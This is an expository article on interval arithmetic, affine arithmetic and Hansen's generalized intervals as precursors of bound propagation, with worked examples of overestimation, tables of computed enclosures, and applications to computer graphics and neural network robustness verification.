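# Affine arithmetic and Taylor models as precursors of zonotope and symbolic bound propagation

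## Why interval arithmetic overestimates

Affine arithmetic and Taylor models take a range of possible inputs to a formula and return bounds that are certain to contain every possible output. Both grew out of interval arithmetic, an older and simpler method with the same guarantee, and both address the same weakness in it: its bounds are often far too wide. Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (1993), and Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed Taylor models during the same decade. From 2018 on, researchers addressed this weakness with closely similar constructions in tools for proving that a neural network behaves correctly on a whole region of inputs.

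### The rules of interval arithmetic

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b. The sum of two intervals is the set of all sums x + y with x in one interval and y in the other, and the same definition serves for the other operations. The endpoints are enough to compute the result. For a sum, one adds the two lower endpoints and the two upper ones:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

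A difference is smallest when the first number is as small and the second as large as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

The extremes of a product always lie at some pairing of endpoints, so one computes all four products and keeps the smallest and the largest:

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

For example, [2, 4] + [−3, 2] = [−1, 6] and [2, 4] × [−3, 2] = [−12, 8]. Division by an interval [c, d] that does not contain zero is multiplication by [1/d, 1/c]. An increasing function, such as the square root, maps the two endpoints to the endpoints of the result. A computer must round the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up so that the interval always contains the true value.

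Interval arithmetic bounds a formula by replacing each operation in it with its interval counterpart. *Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) calls a paper by the Japanese scientist Teruo Sunaga probably the most important for the development of the method, although it drew little attention until Ramon Moore published the first book on the subject in the 1960s. The method is sound, meaning that the computed interval always contains the formula's true range, but soundness does not limit how much wider than the true range that interval can be.

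### The dependency problem

If x is in [4, 6], interval subtraction evaluates x − x as [4 − 6, 6 − 4] = [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. The rule uses only the endpoints, so its result also covers impossible cases, such as the first x being 4 and the second being 6. Interval arithmetic treats repeated or related quantities as independent, which is called the dependency problem.

A more typical case, which Comba and Stolfi used, is x(10 − x) on the same interval. The rules give 10 − x in [4, 6], and then

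x(10 − x) in [4, 6] × [4, 6] = [16, 36].

The true range is [24, 25], since the expression reaches 25 at x = 5 and falls to 24 at both ends. The upper bound of 36 would require x = 6 and 10 − x = 6 at once. The computed interval is 20 times as wide as the true one.

The result of interval evaluation depends on how the formula is written. Alefeld and Mayer restate Moore's theorem that interval evaluation of a continuous function gives the exact range if each variable occurs at most once in the expression. Completing the square turns x(10 − x) into 25 − (x − 5)², where x occurs once. Then x − 5 lies in [−1, 1], its square lies in [0, 1] if squaring is treated as a single operation, and the result is exactly [24, 25]. Few expressions can be rewritten this way.

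The choice between two algebraically equal forms of an expression can decide whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example. Proving that neighbouring trajectories of a controlled system approach each other requires showing that a certain expression is never positive. With the products multiplied out, interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5], which doesn't rule out positive values. A factored form gives [−5, 0] over the same input ranges, which is enough for the proof.

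### Error explosion and the cost of splitting

Narrowing the input interval shrinks the absolute error of interval arithmetic, but not necessarily the relative error. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, define the overestimation factor of an operation as the computed width divided by the true width. For x(10 − x) on [3, 5], interval arithmetic gives [15, 35] and the true range is [21, 25], so the factor is 5. On [3.9, 4.1], it gives [23.01, 25.01] and the true range is [23.79, 24.19], so the factor is still 5.

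Let x lie in [c − r, c + r], with c − r at least 0 and c + r at most 5. The interval product has width 20r, and the true range has width 4r(5 − c). Their ratio, the overestimation factor, is 5/(5 − c), which stays constant as the interval narrows around c because it does not depend on r. At c = 5, where the function has its maximum, the true width is only r², so the factor is 20/r and grows as the interval narrows. It is 20 on [4, 6] and 200 on [4.9, 5.1].

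In a long computation the result of one step is the input of the next, and the overestimation factors tend to multiply. Three steps with a factor of 5 each make 125, and ten make nearly ten million. Comba and Stolfi call this "error explosion". Their example is the function

g(x) = √(x² − x + 1/2) / √(x² + 1/2),

which they evaluate on 16 equal pieces of [−2, 2]. Anyone who applies g again and again to a number soon arrives close to 0.559, whatever the starting point. The intervals behave differently. On the piece [0.5, 0.75] the true range of g is about [0.541, 0.577], but x occurs three times in the formula and the interval rules give [0, 0.866]. Feeding each result back in, and discarding the impossible negative values under the root, gives upper bounds of 1.58, 2.45 and 3.61 with the lower bound stuck at 0. After two steps the true range is already less than 0.01 wide.

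The obvious remedy is to split the input into pieces, evaluate each piece separately and take the union of the results. For x(10 − x), splitting [4, 6] into equal pieces gives the following enclosures.

| Pieces | Enclosure | Width (true width 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [16, 36] | 20 |
| 2 | [20, 30] | 10 |
| 4 | [22, 27.5] | 5.5 |
| 10 | [23.2, 26] | 2.8 |
| 100 | [23.92, 25.1] | 1.18 |

For an even number k of pieces, the width is 1 + 18/k, so reducing the excess to one per cent takes 1,800 evaluations of a formula with two operations. Comba and Stolfi give a similar general rule that a result too wide by a factor of 1,000 will probably need about 1,000 sub-intervals. Alefeld and Mayer give the corresponding theorem for n variables. Cutting every side of the input box into k parts produces kⁿ boxes but divides the error bound only by k. Reducing the error bound tenfold with ten inputs therefore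 requires ten billion evaluations.

### The wrapping effect

Interval arithmetic has another source of overestimation when a computation tracks several quantities together. Intervals for x and y describe an axis-aligned box in the plane. If the true set of pairs (x, y) is tilted, the box around it contains points outside the set. The wrapping effect is the overestimation from enclosing a rotated or sheared set in such a box at every step.

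The standard example is a rotation, which Moore studied. Start with the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and turn it by 45 degrees, so that

x′ = (x − y)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2.

The turned square extends to ±√2 along each axis, so the smallest box around it is [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2]. Turning this box by another 45 degrees and boxing the result gives [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], although the original square, after the same two turns, coincides with itself. Each step multiplies the width of the box by √2. After eight steps the square has made one full revolution, and the box is 16 times as wide as the square, with 256 times its area.

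In their account of Moore's example in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, Zhang and Yap (2026) note that a turn by an angle θ enlarges the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Smaller steps therefore make the final box larger. Over one revolution, sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees enlarge the box by a factor of 72, and this factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps become finer. This is awkward in simulations of physical systems, where small time steps are the usual way to gain accuracy.

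In a single rotation step, the formulas for x′ and y′ each contain x once and y once, so by Moore's theorem both computed ranges are exact and there is no dependency problem in the narrow sense. The overestimation comes from combining the two ranges into a box. The box contains the point (√2, √2), although the rotation maps no point of the original square there, and the next rotation starts from this enlarged set. Rewriting the formulas for one step cannot help, because they already give exact ranges. This overestimation and the dependency problem share a cause, which is that a list of intervals does not record how one quantity depends on another. Substituting the first rotation into the second gives x″ = ((x − y) − (x + y))/2, in which x occurs twice, so the dependency problem reappears.

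*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) looks beyond rotations to repeated steps of the form x → Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a vector. The exact values converge if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The interval widths, however, are multiplied at each step by |A|, the matrix of the absolute values of A's entries, so contributions with opposite signs no longer cancel. Revol's example is a digital filter in which each new value is 1.8 times the last one minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a nearly constant input. Its matrix has spectral radius 0.95, and the output settles near 14. The matrix of absolute values has spectral radius 2.21, so the interval widths more than double with each step. They grow from 0.1 at the first step to 117 at the tenth and about 10³³ at the hundredth.

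Rudolf Lohner's method, which predates the methods described in later sections, reduces this overestimation by keeping the set in a coordinate system that rotates with it. Zhang and Yap covered Moore's rotating square with small boxes to a fixed tolerance. With Lohner's method, their algorithm needed 85 boxes at every stage of the revolution, but when they propagated plain boxes instead, the number rose as the square turned.

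### Neural networks and interval bound propagation

Both effects occur in a feed-forward neural network, which is a long chain of simple operations. The network passes a vector of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, through a sequence of layers. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b, where training has fixed the matrix W and the vector b. An activation function then acts on each component of z separately. The most common is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Affine layers and activation functions alternate until the last affine layer, which outputs a score for each possible label. The network assigns the label with the highest score.

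Small, deliberate changes to an image can alter the label a network gives it, even when a person would hardly notice them. A network is robust at a given input if every input within a stated distance of it receives the same label. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially this definition. If each component may change by at most ε, the permitted inputs form a box. The network is then robust if, for every wrong label, that label's score minus the right label's score stays negative over the whole box. Checking robustness therefore means bounding the range of a function, as with x(10 − x) on [4, 6]. A sound upper bound below zero for every wrong label proves robustness, but a positive bound is inconclusive because the excess may come from overestimation.

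Interval bound propagation is interval arithmetic applied to this function layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by its centre μ and its radius r, the vector of half-widths. An affine layer changes them to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r.

The ReLU is non-decreasing, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The radius formula contains the same matrix of absolute values that determines the widths in Revol's filter.

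A network with two inputs is enough to show the loss. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Interval bound propagation puts z₁ and z₂ in [−2, 2], both ReLU outputs in [0, 2], and y in [0, 4]. The true range of y is [0, 2]. To reach 4, both z₁ and z₂ would have to equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the input range. This affine layer is the 45-degree rotation up to scaling and a reflection, and the excess comes from enclosing a tilted square in an axis-aligned box. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls the excess from replacing a layer's true set with a larger one "geometric loss", and keeps the tilted set instead of a box.

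That paper distinguishes geometric loss from the loss at the activation function, which depends on the input range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU returns its input unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0, so in both cases it is exactly linear. When l < 0 < u, no single linear function matches the ReLU over the whole range, and it is called unstable. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) depicts the full rectangle of pairs (z, ReLU(z)) that interval bound propagation keeps in this case, most of which cannot occur. For example, with z in [−2, 2], the true range of ReLU(z) − z is [0, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [−2, 2] = [−2, 4].

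Some of the excess is easy to avoid. Suppose that the right label has the score 3a and a wrong one 2a, where a is a hidden value in [1, 2]. Bounding the scores separately gives [3, 6] and [2, 4], so the wrong score minus the right one lies in [−4, 1], which leaves robustness undecided. Subtracting the formulas first gives −a, which lies in [−2, −1] and shows that the right label always scores higher. Gowal and colleagues merge the last affine layer with the comparison of scores for this reason. Hidden affine layers cannot be merged in the same way, because a ReLU separates each one from the next. The excess from each layer carries into the next, so the bounds become steadily looser in a deep network, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) points out.

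Early verifiers, programs that try to prove such properties, ran into this difficulty. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which presents the verifier ReluVal, attributes the loose results of plain intervals to dependency on the inputs. ReluVal tightens the bounds partly by splitting input intervals repeatedly. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) justifies splitting on the grounds that the error falls as the input interval narrows. Splitting is practical for a network with a handful of inputs, but halving every input range of a 784-pixel image just once yields 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

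Interval bounds are nevertheless still used in training. Gowal and colleagues added the interval bound on the worst-case scores to the quantity that training minimises, and found that the network adapts until the bound is fairly tight. They measured the verified error rate, the share of test images for which a network's correct answer remains unproven, with an exact solver instead of interval bounds. For handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate fell from 19.32 per cent for the best earlier method to 8.05 per cent. This result depends on training the network to suit the bound, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that interval bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the method of choice for training networks with provable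 robustness, but reports that tighter bounds are preferred in verifiers that split a problem into cases until they reach an answer.

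## Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic records how quantities depend on each other by writing each one as a linear expression in the same unknowns. Comba and Stolfi designed it for computer graphics, where a program must often decide whether a curved surface passes through a region of space.

### Affine forms and noise symbols

An affine form represents an uncertain quantity x as

x̂ = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

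The coefficients are known real numbers. Each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty, such as the tolerance of an input or the error of an earlier approximation. The number x₀ is the central value, and the other coefficients are the partial deviations. The i-th term can move the total by at most |xᵢ| in either direction, so the range of the form is

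[x₀ − r, x₀ + r], where r = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|.

The number r is the radius of the form. Conversely, an input that may lie anywhere in [a, b] becomes the form (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)εₖ, where εₖ is a symbol that no other form contains. For example, x in [4, 6] becomes 5 + ε₁.

Several affine forms may contain the same noise symbol, which then has the same value in all of them. Stolfi and de Figueiredo call this the fundamental invariant of the method: at every moment, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. Comba and Stolfi illustrate a shared symbol with the forms

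x̂ = 10 + 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄ and ŷ = 20 − 3ε₁ + ε₃ + 4ε₄.

With these forms, x lies in [6, 14] and y in [12, 28]. Adding the two intervals gives [18, 42] for x + y, while adding the forms gives 30 − ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + 3ε₄, which lies in [24, 36]. This second range is half as wide because ε₁ and ε₄ have opposite signs in the two forms, so their terms partly cancel. The possible pairs (x, y) fill a zonotope, here a centrally symmetric polygon inside the rectangle of the two intervals.

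### Exact operations

Sums, differences and multiplication by constants need no approximation. For constants α, β and ζ, one collects the coefficients of each noise symbol:

αx̂ + βŷ + ζ = (αx₀ + βy₀ + ζ) + (αx₁ + βy₁)ε₁ + … + (αxₙ + βyₙ)εₙ.

Apart from rounding, this form keeps all the information x̂ and ŷ give about the result. For example, x̂ − x̂ is exactly 0, and (x̂ + ŷ) − x̂ is exactly ŷ. If a computation uses only such operations, the range of the final form is the true range, however many steps there are.

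Affine arithmetic therefore avoids the wrapping effect for the rotating square. Its coordinates are x = ε₁ and y = ε₂. The first turn by 45 degrees gives x′ = (ε₁ − ε₂)/√2 and y′ = (ε₁ + ε₂)/√2. The second gives x″ = (x′ − y′)/√2 = −ε₂ and y″ = (x′ + y′)/√2 = ε₁. This is the original square, whereas boxing it after each turn doubled its width.

*DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, from Siegfried Rump's Matlab toolbox for reliable computing, INTLAB, contains a similar test. The test multiplies the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] five times by a matrix with spectral radius 0.866, so the true set shrinks. With interval arithmetic, the computed range of the first coordinate grows to [−3.09, 3.09], while affine arithmetic gives [−0.72, 0.72], which is exact up to rounding.

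### Approximating other operations

Products, square roots and reciprocals of affine forms are not linear in the noise symbols. For these, Comba and Stolfi first choose an affine function of the existing noise symbols that lies close to the true result. They then add one term, zₖεₖ, with a fresh noise symbol. Its coefficient zₖ must be at least as large as the greatest difference between the true result and the affine function over all possible values of the noise symbols. The new form is

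ẑ = z₀ + z₁ε₁ + … + zₙεₙ + zₖεₖ.

This step loses information because later operations treat εₖ as an independent unknown, even though the approximation error is a function of ε₁, …, εₙ. The size of zₖ measures the loss.

An affine function of n noise symbols has n + 1 coefficients to choose. For a function f of one variable, such as the square root, the choice reduces to a line αx + β. To see why, take any affine function g of the noise symbols whose error is at most δ, and let all the symbols move together from one extreme to the other by setting each εᵢ to t or −t, with the same sign as xᵢ. As t goes from −1 to 1, x̂ runs through its whole range and g changes linearly, so along this path g equals αx + β for some α and β. The line αx + β therefore differs from f(x) by at most δ for every x in the range. Since f depends on the noise symbols only through x, the affine form αx̂ + β is at least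 as good an approximation as g everywhere. The coefficients of the result are

z₀ = αx₀ + β, zᵢ = αxᵢ and zₖ = δ.

The problem has become that of fitting a line to a curve on an interval, whatever the number of noise symbols.

### Multiplication

Multiplying out two affine forms gives

x̂ŷ = x₀y₀ + (x₀y₁ + y₀x₁)ε₁ + … + (x₀yₙ + y₀xₙ)εₙ + Q,

where Q = (x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ)(y₁ε₁ + … + yₙεₙ). Everything except Q is already affine. If u and v are the radii of x̂ and ŷ, the two factors of Q lie in [−u, u] and [−v, v], so Q lies in [−uv, uv]. The simplest product rule therefore replaces Q with uvεₖ.

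For x(10 − x) with x in [4, 6], the affine forms of the two factors are x̂ = 5 + ε₁ and 10 − x̂ = 5 − ε₁. The coefficient of ε₁ in their product is 5 × (−1) + 5 × 1 = 0. Both forms have radius 1, so the new error term ε₂ has coefficient 1 × 1 = 1. The product is 25 + ε₂, which has the range [24, 26].

The error term is a product of two radii, so it falls by a factor of 100 when the inputs become ten times narrower. For x(10 − x), shrinking the input interval around 4 left interval arithmetic's overestimation factor at 5, but it reduces the affine factor from 1.5 to 1.05.

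| Range of x | True range | Interval arithmetic | Affine arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 6] | [24, 25] | [16, 36] | [24, 26] |
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.01, 25.01] | [23.79, 24.21] |

At a maximum or minimum of the function, the linear part vanishes and only the error term remains, so the factor does not approach 1 as the input narrows. Around x = 5, it stays at 2.

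A tighter bound on Q removes some of this excess. In the first row of the table, Q is −ε₁², which lies in [−1, 0]. Replacing it with −0.5 + 0.5ε₂ instead of ε₂ gives 24.5 + 0.5ε₂, which has the true range [24, 25]. In general, if a and b are the smallest and largest values of Q, the best replacement is (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)εₖ. Comba and Stolfi mention a way to compute a and b exactly, but doubt that it is worth the extra computation. The simple bound can be four times as wide as the range of Q, although they state that it is at most twice as wide. For (ε₁ + ε₂)(ε₁ − ε₂) = ε₁² − ε₂², the range is [−1, 1] and the simple bound is [−4, 4].

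Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, describe another bound on Q. They combine the two products that contain the same pair εᵢεⱼ before taking absolute values, add up the positive and negative coefficients of the squares εᵢ² separately, and count only the sum with the larger absolute value. In this example the two products ε₁ε₂ cancel and each sum has size 1, so the bound is [−1, 1], which is exact. But they found the practical benefit limited, since the linear terms usually contribute far more to the radius than Q does.

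In their worked example, Comba and Stolfi bound (10 + x + r)(10 − x + s), where x in [−2, 2] and r and s in [−1, 1] vary independently. Interval arithmetic gives [7, 13] × [7, 13] = [49, 169]. The affine rule gives 100 + 10ε₂ + 10ε₃ + 9ε₄, which lies in [71, 129]. Their paper lists the true range as [71, 121], but the lower end is wrong. Both factors are positive, so the product is smallest when r = s = −1, where it equals 81 − x² and is at least 77. The true range is therefore [77, 121]. The affine result is about 1.3 times as wide as the true range, and the interval result about 2.7 times.

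### Chebyshev and min-range approximations

For a function of one variable, the Chebyshev approximation is the line that minimises the largest error on the interval. If the curve bends only one way, this line has the same slope as the chord joining the curve's endpoints. It runs midway between that chord and the parallel tangent, which touches the curve at an interior point.

The min-range approximation instead makes the resulting affine form's range as narrow as possible. When the function is monotonic and either convex or concave, the approximation uses the function's slope at the flatter endpoint. The range of the result then equals the function's true range.

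Rump and Kashiwagi give both approximations of 1/x on [a, b], where 0 < a < b. In the table, each has the form αx + β, with an error of at most δ.

| | Chebyshev | Min-range |
|---|---|---|
| α | −1/(ab) | −1/b² |
| β | (√a + √b)²/(2ab) | (a + b)²/(2ab²) |
| δ | (√b − √a)²/(2ab) | (b − a)²/(2ab²) |
| Line on [1, 2] | −0.5x + 1.457 | −0.25x + 1.125 |
| Error on [1, 2] | 0.043 | 0.125 |
| Range of the result on [1, 2] | [0.414, 1] | [0.5, 1] |

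The Chebyshev error is about a third of the min-range error, so more of the uncertainty in the result is expressed through the symbol of x and can cancel later. For example, multiplying the result by x̂ = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁ should give 1. The Chebyshev form gives [0.83, 1.29], the min-range form [0.625, 1.625], and plain intervals [0.5, 2].

The Chebyshev form has the smaller error, but its range can contain values the function never takes. On [1, 9], its range for 1/x is [−0.33, 1], although 1/x is positive there. If the next step is a logarithm or another division, the computation stops. The min-range form avoids this failure because its range is [0.11, 1]. De Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, list sign preservation as the advantage of the min-range choice.

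Neither the min-range nor the Chebyshev approximation is better in every computation. In INTLAB, evaluating the nine-term expansion of (x − 3)⁸ for x within 0.0001 of 4 gives [0.978, 1.026] with Chebyshev and a wider [0.945, 1.063] with min-range. The true range is about [0.9992, 1.0008], and interval arithmetic gives [−658, 660]. For sin(x − x²) on [0.5, 0.6], min-range is tighter, giving [0.2377, 0.2475] compared with [0.2377, 0.2499] for Chebyshev.

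For a formula by Rump and Kashiwagi that combines a logarithm, a cosine, an arctangent and a hyperbolic cosine on [0, 1], the min-range mode does no better than interval arithmetic. The Chebyshev mode narrows the result from [−0.79, 2.54] to [0.29, 1.70], which proves that the function has no zero on [0, 1].

Such gains can accumulate over a chain of operations. On [0.5, 0.75], the function g from Comba and Stolfi's example of error explosion has a true range of about [0.541, 0.577]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.866], while affine arithmetic with a Chebyshev approximation at each square, root and reciprocal gives about [0.52, 0.59].

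### Rounding

Outward rounding keeps an interval sound, but the coefficients of an affine form have no safe rounding direction, because other forms may contain the same noise symbols.

Rounding a coefficient either up or down can make a later range too narrow. Suppose that a computer keeps three decimals and has to store z = (1/3)ε₁, and that w = 0.4ε₁. If it rounds 1/3 up to 0.334, it computes w − z as 0.066ε₁, but the true difference can reach 0.0667. If it rounds 1/3 down to 0.333, it computes w + z as 0.733ε₁, but the true sum can reach 0.7333.

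The solution is to keep the rounded coefficient and add a separate error term, for instance 0.333ε₁ + 0.001ε₂. Overestimating the coefficient of ε₂ is safe because no other form contains ε₂. In floating-point arithmetic, even an addition may therefore create a new noise symbol. In a non-affine operation, the program adds the rounding errors to the term that already covers the approximation error.

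### Growth in the number of noise symbols

If each operation adds one new symbol, a computation of m operations on n input symbols can produce forms with n + m terms. Each operation takes time and memory proportional to the length of its operands, so the whole computation takes time and memory of order m(n + m), compared with order m for intervals. Comba and Stolfi reduce both by storing only the terms with non-zero coefficients.

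The extra symbols allow an approximation error to partly cancel when it reaches a later result by two routes. In u = x/y, v = √u, z = u − v, the division error has its own symbol, which appears in both u and v. The subtraction cancels part of this error, whereas interval arithmetic would add the two contributions. The cancellation occurs only if the program computes a repeated subexpression once and reuses the result. Evaluating x² twice in (x² + 1)/(x² − 1) creates two unrelated symbols for the same error.

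A program can condense a form by replacing several terms with a single term in a new symbol, whose coefficient is the sum of the absolute values of the old coefficients. The form 3 + ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ + 0.2ε₃ becomes 3 + ε₁ + 0.3ε₄. Its range is still [1.7, 4.3], but it no longer shares ε₂ and ε₃ with other forms, so subtracting the original from the condensed form gives a range of [−0.6, 0.6] instead of 0. Each condensation must use a different new symbol. If a program uses the same one for the condensed terms of two forms and lets them cancel, it treats unrelated errors as equal and the bounds are no longer sound. *Fast Ray Tracing of Arbitrary Implicit Surfaces with Interval and Affine Arithmetic* (Knoll, Hijazi and colleagues, 2009) criticises an earlier ray caster because its condensed forms did not preserve soundness for general formulas.

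*YalAA* (Kiel, 2012), a paper on a software library for affine arithmetic, describes variants that condense after every operation. Messine's AF1 form, from 2002, keeps one symbol for each input and puts all other errors into a single extra term, so the length of the forms stays fixed. Coefficients of that term add in absolute value and never cancel, which keeps the method sound. His AF2 form uses three extra terms, for errors of either sign, positive errors and negative errors, which gives tighter bounds on squares. For x̂ = 2 + ε₁, the square is 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₁². Because ε₁² lies between 0 and 1, AF2 obtains the range [0, 9], while the simple product rule gives [−1, 9].

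The Hénon map shows how much discarding correlations can widen the bounds. It takes a pair (x, y) to (1 − ax² + y, bx), and Rump and Kashiwagi iterate it with a = 1.057 and b = 0.3 from starting values uncertain by 0.00001. With ordinary intervals, the bounds become infinite after 46 iterations. With affine forms that collect approximation and rounding errors in a single component without noise symbols, they become infinite after 74. Giving these errors new symbols keeps the bounds narrow for all 500 iterations of the experiment. In INTLAB, a run with these parameters starts with two uncertain values and ends with 2,502 noise symbols.

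Rump and Kashiwagi see no reliable way to reduce the number of error symbols. Deleting symbols that no longer occur in any variable is safe, but it requires a list of all variables in use, which Matlab does not supply. Merging the smallest terms is always possible, but even a small term may matter later.

### Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic

Eldon Hansen's *A Generalized Interval Arithmetic* (1975) tracked linear dependence on the inputs before affine arithmetic did. Comba and Stolfi did not cite it in 1993, but de Figueiredo and Stolfi later compared the two methods. Hansen's method also writes each quantity as an affine expression in symbols between −1 and 1, but its coefficients are intervals and its symbols are a fixed set that represents the input variables. Errors that arise during the computation widen the coefficients instead of receiving new symbols.

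This difference matters when a later step uses an intermediate result more than once. For x = 2 + ε₁, a Hansen-type form can enclose x² as [4, 5] + 4ε₁. Subtracting this form from itself cancels the ε₁ term but leaves [4, 5] − [4, 5] = [−1, 1]. In affine arithmetic, x² is 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0. De Figueiredo and Stolfi therefore note that affine operations are not exact in Hansen's method and that it misses direct correlations between intermediate values.

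Hansen's forms have the advantage of never growing longer than the list of inputs. The AF1 form has the same property and, for the same reason, no longer distinguishes one computational error from another. Kiel also reports a proposal to use small interval coefficients for the rounding errors of affine forms, which makes affine arithmetic even more similar to Hansen's method. He could not cite a fair experimental comparison of the two, and suggested adding Hansen's method to his library to make one.

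### Experiments in computer graphics

Graphics programs often need to locate an implicit surface, the set of points where a function F(x, y, z) equals zero. A program bounds F over a box. If the bounds exclude zero, no part of the surface lies in the box, and the program discards it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats the test on each piece, down to a minimum size. The resulting tree of boxes is an octree, or a quadtree in the plane. Overestimation never removes a box that the surface enters, but it leaves empty boxes in the tree.

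The 1993 paper contains one measured comparison, on the curve x² + y² + xy − (xy)²/2 − 1/4 = 0 in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The curve passes through 66 of the smallest cells, which both methods kept. Interval arithmetic also kept 180 empty cells after 847 evaluations, while affine arithmetic kept 4 after 451. Comba and Stolfi did not report running times.

They also argued that affine arithmetic should help with ray tracing, which follows a ray of light through a scene until it meets a surface, but they gave no measurements. Along a ray, the three coordinates are linear functions of one variable t, and interval arithmetic does not keep track of this connection. For example, the ray x = y = t never meets the plane x − y + 0.5 = 0. For t in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − y + 0.5 by [−0.5, 1.5], which contains zero, while affine arithmetic gives exactly 0.5. The coefficient of the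 symbol for t also estimates the slope of F along the ray, which a program can use to predict where the ray hits the surface.

Affine arithmetic can need fewer evaluations than interval arithmetic and still take longer. In *Adaptive enumeration of implicit surfaces with affine arithmetic*, de Figueiredo and Stolfi (1995) timed both methods on a surface of degree four. At the tenth level of subdivision, affine arithmetic took 6.7 million evaluations and kept 2.5 million boxes, while interval arithmetic took 14.1 million evaluations and kept 5.3 million boxes. The computation with affine arithmetic took 4.3 times as long, because each evaluation took about nine times as long. The 1996 journal version reports much smaller octrees and faster rendering. Both results can hold, because a smaller octree can be faster to render however long it took to build.

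de Cusatis, de Figueiredo and Gattass (1999), in *Interval methods for ray casting implicit surfaces with affine arithmetic*, put affine forms in place of intervals in existing ray-casting methods. Their test surfaces included a sphere, a torus, a double torus and the self-intersecting Steiner surface. On surfaces such as the last two the results were mixed.

Knoll and colleagues sped up affine ray tracing by reducing each form to three numbers and computing on a graphics processor. Their forms are equivalent to AF1 with a single input symbol, which represents the position along the ray. Forms with two or six symbols gave tighter bounds but slowed rendering. The table gives some of their results in frames per second, for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at the same precision setting.

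| Surface | Intervals | Reduced affine forms |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 75 | 147 |
| Mitchell | 16 | 58 |
| Tangle | 15 | 68 |
| Barth decic | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| Decocube | 28 | 27 |
| 4-bretzel | 78 | 48 |
| Superquadric | 119 | 8.3 |

The gains were largest for functions that multiply long polynomials together, where intervals overestimate most. For the superquadric, which consists mainly of integer powers, intervals were about 14 times as fast. Knoll and colleagues attribute this to an efficient interval rule for such powers. Their programs ignore rounding errors because they consider them negligible at the precision a picture needs, so the speeds are for a method that is not strictly sound.

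All these programs use affine arithmetic mainly as a replacement for intervals, converting each result back to an interval for the test. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that a program gains more by keeping the tilted enclosure. Approximating a function of n inputs within a tolerance τ takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/τⁿ with boxes, but only 1/τ^(n/2) with tilted enclosures. For one input, a tolerance 100 times smaller requires 100 times as many evaluations with boxes and 10 times as many with tilted enclosures. In an example by de Figueiredo and Stolfi, 8 rotated rectangles computed from affine forms cover a plane curve for which interval arithmetic needs 32 boxes.

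### Numerical strengths and weaknesses

Rump and Kashiwagi tested affine arithmetic on general numerical problems and found its greatest advantage in long computations with narrow inputs. In one test, they used Gaussian elimination to solve a system of 20 linear equations whose coefficients were uncertain by about one part in 10⁸. Interval arithmetic placed the first unknown between −202 and 210, and affine arithmetic placed it between 4.05967 and 4.05973. The median radius of the affine results was about two million times smaller, although the computation took 1.58 seconds instead of 0.07. The comparison somewhat favors affine arithmetic because, as Rump and Kashiwagi acknowledge, plain elimination is usually not the preferred method for interval systems.

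Affine arithmetic improves less on interval arithmetic when the inputs are wide. To find the minimum of Branin's function, a standard test problem in two variables, INTLAB divides the domain into 256 boxes and tries to exclude each one by proving that it contains no point where both partial derivatives are zero. Interval arithmetic excludes 229 boxes and affine arithmetic excludes 245. For the expanded form of (x − 3)⁸ on [1, 2], where the true range is [1, 256], affine arithmetic gives roughly [−44,000, 52,000], which is about a third as wide as the interval result but still too wide to be useful.

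In some cases affine arithmetic is worse than interval arithmetic. If x lies in [1, 3], the simple product rule gives

(2 + ε₁)(2 + ε₁) = 4 + 4ε₁ + ε₂,

with the range [−1, 9]. Interval multiplication gives [1, 9], which is exact. The extra width can stop a calculation altogether. Intervals bound 1/x² correctly by [1/9, 1], while the affine computation has to divide by a range that contains zero.

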